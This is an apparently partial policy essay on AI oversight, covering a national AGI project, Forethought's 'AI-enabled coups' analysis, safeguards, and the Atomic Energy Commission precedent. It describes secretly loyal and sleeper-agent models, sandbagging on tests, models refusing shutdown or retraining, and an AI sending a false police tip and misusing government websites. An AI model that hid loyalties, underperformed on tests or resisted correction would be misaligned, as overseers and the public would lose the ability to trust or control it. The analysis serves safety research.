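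Close ties between the government and leading developers can also shut other people out. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. These laboratories can't easily follow rules they haven't seen, and voters can't judge whether the rules protect them.

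But an overseer that keeps its distance may not understand what it is overseeing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has things no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computers and experts in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has an interest in arguing this, since it would rather deal with one federal regulator than with many states, but the claim is plausible. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic sponsor of the American AI Security Act, similarly argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A tester assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to know which details are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret.

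Officials who work closely with companies can also confront them. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites, the Super Intelligence Force said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional". It is unclear which law would let the Force punish a company that stayed silent. But the statement went well beyond the accord, in which companies had promised to find and fix such problems but had not promised to report them to the government.

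The government could keep most of the expertise and reduce the conflict by having one agency test models and another decide whether to approve them. The NSA is well placed to test a model's hacking abilities, but news reports in the spring said it was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos itself. It might be tempted to approve a model it wanted, or to keep a dangerous one for its own use. Those temptations would matter less if the NSA sent its findings to a civilian agency that bought no AI for military or intelligence work, and that agency made the decision and published its reasons.

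State regulators have less access to secrets but also less reason to care who wins a race with China. They still have interests of their own. California's attorney general, for example, also used his negotiations with OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

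## A single national AI project and the conditions for self-restraint

American laws and bills on AI assume that several companies develop frontier models while the government oversees them from outside. Some people would instead merge the leading American developers into one project that the government runs or backs. In such a unified organisation, the same leadership would decide on an action and on whether it is safe. The merger would also end the competition that lets developers check one another. For example, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar break-ins. Researchers who distrust one developer can also move to another. A single project would have no equal to compare itself with, and researchers who distrusted it would have nowhere else to do the same work.

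Such a merger does not look imminent. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were "a government project", but that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies outright, and expects governments to gain influence more gradually through shareholdings, large contracts, control over computing power and national security vetoes.

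Governments can already delay a model's release without owning its developer. Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat*, an opinion piece hostile to the AI industry, mentions that OpenAI delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

### The case for merging

The best-known argument for a national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness*, published that June, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not believe a startup could protect its models from Chinese spies. He also trusted the military chain of command, together with courts, Congress and elections, more than a chief executive who answers only to a board. And he thought a secure lead over China would let the project slow down when the work became most dangerous.

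In 2024 a US congressional commission called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". By contrast, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control.

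The argument from public authority assumes that Congress and the courts could see what a national AI project was doing. They saw very little of the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into military spending, agreed not to look into one of the project's plants. He learned the details only after he became president.

### Security, racing and power

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether merging Western AGI projects into one would be good or bad. They guessed that it was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

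A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, spies would have more employees and buildings to target. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason why the government could not protect several companies, or force them to protect themselves, but they say they are not security experts.

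A merger would reduce racing among American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove some useful rivalry, since companies have reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might slow the race while preserving those incentives.

A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. By pooling its chips, the United States might build a bigger lead and so be able to pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American merger might also make a pause politically harder. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would struggle to explain why it was pausing, even with a comfortable lead.

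Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though it doesn't know by how much. Companies that compete for customers have to sell them good models fairly soon. A monopoly has less reason to, so the rest of the world would probably get weaker AI, and later. The government could require the project to share its models with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. It could also forbid the project to lobby politicians. But Forethought warns that such arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project's leaders could more easily abandon them.

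The conclusion depends partly on which danger one fears most. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Someone who thought it was 50 per cent and believed a single project would pause could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange. The break-ins of 2026 don't settle the question, because one well-guarded test facility might have prevented them, but a flaw in that facility would have exposed every frontier model in the country.

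Some arrangements also fall between one project and several. A central body could run the safety tests and the most expensive stage of training, and leave the rest to competing companies. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

Hadshar was sceptical of the Manhattan Project model in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She and her colleague William MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, the international organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. An international body would govern the work and hire several competing developers to do it. Forethought describes this as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon.

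An international body would also give other countries a say. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress accelerated sharply enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. If that project were purely American, most of the people it governed would have had no vote on who ran it.

### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize a country. They have in mind systems far more capable than the models of the time, ones that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking.

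A leader could replace employees, officials or soldiers with AI systems that obey him. In one of the report's examples, a developer builds AI engineers and trains them to follow any legal instruction. Some of the human engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would slow the work. The AI engineers will then carry out harmful but legal orders, including an order to secretly make the next model loyal to the chief executive.

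A secretly loyal model appears to serve its users but really works for one person. In 2025 it would have been very hard to build such a loyalty into a prominent AI system, because it took a lot of technical work and somebody would probably have noticed. An executive with obedient AI engineers could do it without telling any human. Each model could then pass the loyalty on to its successor, and the armed forces could eventually buy one of these models. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though the deceptions known in 2025 were easy to discover.

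A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. A chief executive might demand an unmonitored copy to work faster, and a president might demand one for national security. Either would then have better strategic advice, propaganda and hacking tools than anyone who opposed them. They might hide this advantage by telling a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests.

A leader could combine these routes, and a single national project would make that easier. No other developer would know enough about the latest models to find a hidden loyalty, and the project would have no competitors pushing it to sell its best systems. The armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect all their AI.

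### People who can say no

Coup plotters have always needed other people to go along with them. In episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP*, which was about the report, Davidson explained this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that most officers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince each officer that the others have already joined, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the rest don't realize they are the majority.

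The new rulers then need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent with military rule became so widespread that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government.

AI could weaken both of these limits. A military robot would not need convincing, and AI workers could replace people who went on strike. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of an automated army secretly obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during the crisis. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but he believes current law might allow the government to program military robots to follow only the president's orders.

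Much the same applies inside a developer. If AI had done most of the work at OpenAI in 2023, the staff's threat to resign would have mattered much less. A company without human staff would also lack human witnesses, such as the people who noticed the warning signs in the summer of 2026. An AI system might also detect such signs, but it would report them to an outsider only if somebody had set it up to do so.

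Human staff are an imperfect check, especially in a secret project. In July 1945 about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused detailed, public terms of surrender. They could send it only through the chain of command they were objecting to, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing.

### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends several layers of protection, including:

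- Developers train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone hide a loyalty or get around security.
- Separate human teams control different stages of development, and several people review all the code.
- Outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the history of the code.
- The developer stores a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others can tell if someone has tampered with it.
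- Legislators from all major parties, officials and auditors learn what the best models can do and, where it is safe, get to use them.
- The armed forces buy AI from several developers.

The security measures have to work even against the most senior executives, whereas companies normally design security to protect their leaders' decisions from everyone else.

If the government does create a single project, Forethought wants courts, congressional committees and ideally allied countries to oversee it. But an ally that depends on the project's host is unlikely to refuse it much. The Manhattan Project had a form of allied oversight under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, and in 1948, when it badly needed American economic help, it gave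 up its right to refuse.

### Objections to the safeguards

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove these protections but thinks they would still help. Many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so it is worth making one harder to get. A government also can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own. This protection would be much weaker in a single project, because the government would be on both sides of the contract.

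Secrecy is another problem, because auditors need detailed access, but anyone who can use a powerful hacking tool might leak or misuse it. Forethought would share such tools first with the people defending important computer systems, and have several parties monitor their use. If outsiders could not safely use a dangerous model, they could still read the records of what others did with it. This seems a sensible compromise if the project's leaders can't choose which records to hand over.

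Overseers may also be too slow. Hadshar told Qureshi that existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that AI might let people get around them. A committee could spend months arranging a hearing while the project did what would once have been years of research. Power could become concentrated without a coup, with elections continuing while a few people made the important decisions. War or unemployment might distract the public, and rising wealth might make many influential people less likely to object. Hadshar therefore wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have their own frontier AI.

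Safeguards against a human plotter could also make it easier for AI systems to take control. A model that can refuse its leaders' orders because it considers them illegal might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down or accept retraining. Forethought also found no fully satisfactory way to settle what the law requires in a crisis. A committee could stage a coup itself if models always deferred to it, and models that relied on their own judgment might act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

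Many of the safeguards, such as audits, records and tight security, avoid this conflict because they help against both a dishonest executive and a misaligned model. Preventing a human coup may also reduce the danger from AI, because a plotter with few human supporters would have to give AI systems a great deal of power and could not easily supervise them.

Politicians might also use the fear of a coup to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Hadshar accepts that measures to stop one group from seizing power might merely improve another group's chances. This is a good reason to prefer safeguards that bind everyone, such as requiring approval from several people, over replacing an untrusted leader with a supposedly trustworthy one.

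### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already had one organisation both promote a dangerous technology and judge its safety. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over from the Manhattan Project. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging and regulating the new industry.

In 1956 the commission's expert advisers on reactor safety doubted that there was enough evidence that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could operate safely. The commissioners allowed construction to begin anyway and at first kept the advisers' report from the public. Congress responded the next year by making the advisory committee permanent by law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. Trade unions challenged the permit in court, but the Supreme Court sided with the commission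 in 1961. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, without known harm to the public.

The commission also tried to separate its two jobs internally. In 1961 it took its regulatory staff away from the general manager who ran the promotional programmes, and had them report directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners still had both jobs, and the congressional committee that supervised them strongly favoured nuclear power. In the early 1970s, public hearings revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted the emergency cooling systems in reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development to a separate agency.

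The advisers of 1956 had the right information and some independence but no power to refuse. The regulatory staff after 1961 had a separate chain of command almost to the top, but the people at the top also wanted the industry to grow. A national AI project with an internal safety department would have much the same weakness.

The split did not solve everything. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. Operators in Ohio had misunderstood a similar but much less serious incident in 1977, but the new regulator, though independent, had not made sure that the lesson reached Three Mile Island.

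The Atomic Energy Commission is only a rough guide to AI. No commercial reactor had a disaster under its oversight, and Congress split it up partly because of the energy crisis. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. A reactor takes years to build and stays where it is, whereas a developer can change a model in days and copy it in minutes, so slow oversight is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear power.

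### When an organisation can restrain itself

These arguments and the experience of AI developers suggest six conditions for self-restraint. Each condition has some evidence from practice, but the claims that matter most for a national project are still supported only by argument.

| Condition | Observed | Argued |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders divide authority before a dispute | OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for two delays. DeepMind sought independence only after its sale to Google, and failed. | Divided authority would survive a very costly delay. |
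| Overseers have separate information | OpenAI's directors very probably missed warnings that staff saw in 2026. | Outside evaluators can close the gap. |
| Overseers have protected tenure | Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. | Safety staff would object more if they could not lose their jobs. |
| Leaders need people to carry out orders | OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision in 2023. | AI staff would remove this limit. |
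| Leaders cannot quickly amend the rules | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California alone. | A binding rule would hold throughout a long race. |
| An outsider can enforce the rules | Two attorneys general kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. | An enforcer could act in time against a national project. |

An organisation may need several of these conditions at once. When it depends on its staff, they can block a reckless order, but they can also defeat a valid check, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Protected tenure makes it easier for people to object to a dangerous release, but also to ignore good evidence that the release is safe. Neither dependence on staff nor protected tenure is much use without reliable information.

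Protection from dismissal may be harder to arrange in a government project than in a company. Caputo, who proposed such protection for AI safety teams, notes that American law has been moving away from it in government since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about a president's power to dismiss an agency's head. A company can promise its safety chief a fixed term in a contract, but if Congress promised the same to an official in a national project, a court might still let the president dismiss that official.

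A national project would also have fewer outside enforcers. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so California's attorney general would have much less power over a federal laboratory than he has over OpenAI. Most outside oversight would fall to Congress.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some chance of action after the November 2026 elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster, but that it would be hard to get the 67 Senate and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. He sees signs that enough members might support whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting to Congress and kill switches. The first two would help Congress get the independent information it would need before it could enforce anything.

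### How several checks can fail together

Adding overseers does not help much against common-cause failure. The numbers below illustrate this, but they are hypothetical because nobody has measured them at a real AI developer.

Suppose three reviewers examine a model, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

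Now suppose that in 20 per cent of cases, all three rely on the same briefing, which omits the problem, so none of them finds it. In the other 80 per cent, they make independent mistakes as before. The chance that all three miss the problem rises to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.027) = 0.2216, or about 22 per cent, which is about eight times as high as when all their mistakes were independent.

Each reviewer has also become less reliable in this example, but that is not the main reason for the increase. If the reviewers did better when the briefing was complete, so that each still missed only 30 per cent of problems overall, all three would miss the same problem about 20 per cent of the time.

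An organisation that discovered this might add a fourth reviewer, who also misses 30 per cent of problems when properly informed. The benefit depends almost entirely on where that reviewer gets their information.

| Arrangement | Chance that everyone misses the problem |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers with independent mistakes | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers who share a bad briefing in 20% of cases | 22.2% |
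| The same three, plus a fourth who reads the same briefing | 20.6% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with separate information | 6.6% |
| Three reviewers who share a bad briefing in only 10% of cases | 12.4% |

OpenAI's advisory group, executives and board committee all depend heavily on the company's testers, so an evaluator who can question the testers directly is probably more useful than another committee.

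In a national project, the shared source of error might be an AI system. If one model summarised the test results, monitored the staff and helped the auditors read the records, a hidden loyalty in that model would mislead everyone who relied on it. The auditors could guard against this by using an equally capable model from another developer, but there might not be one after a merger.
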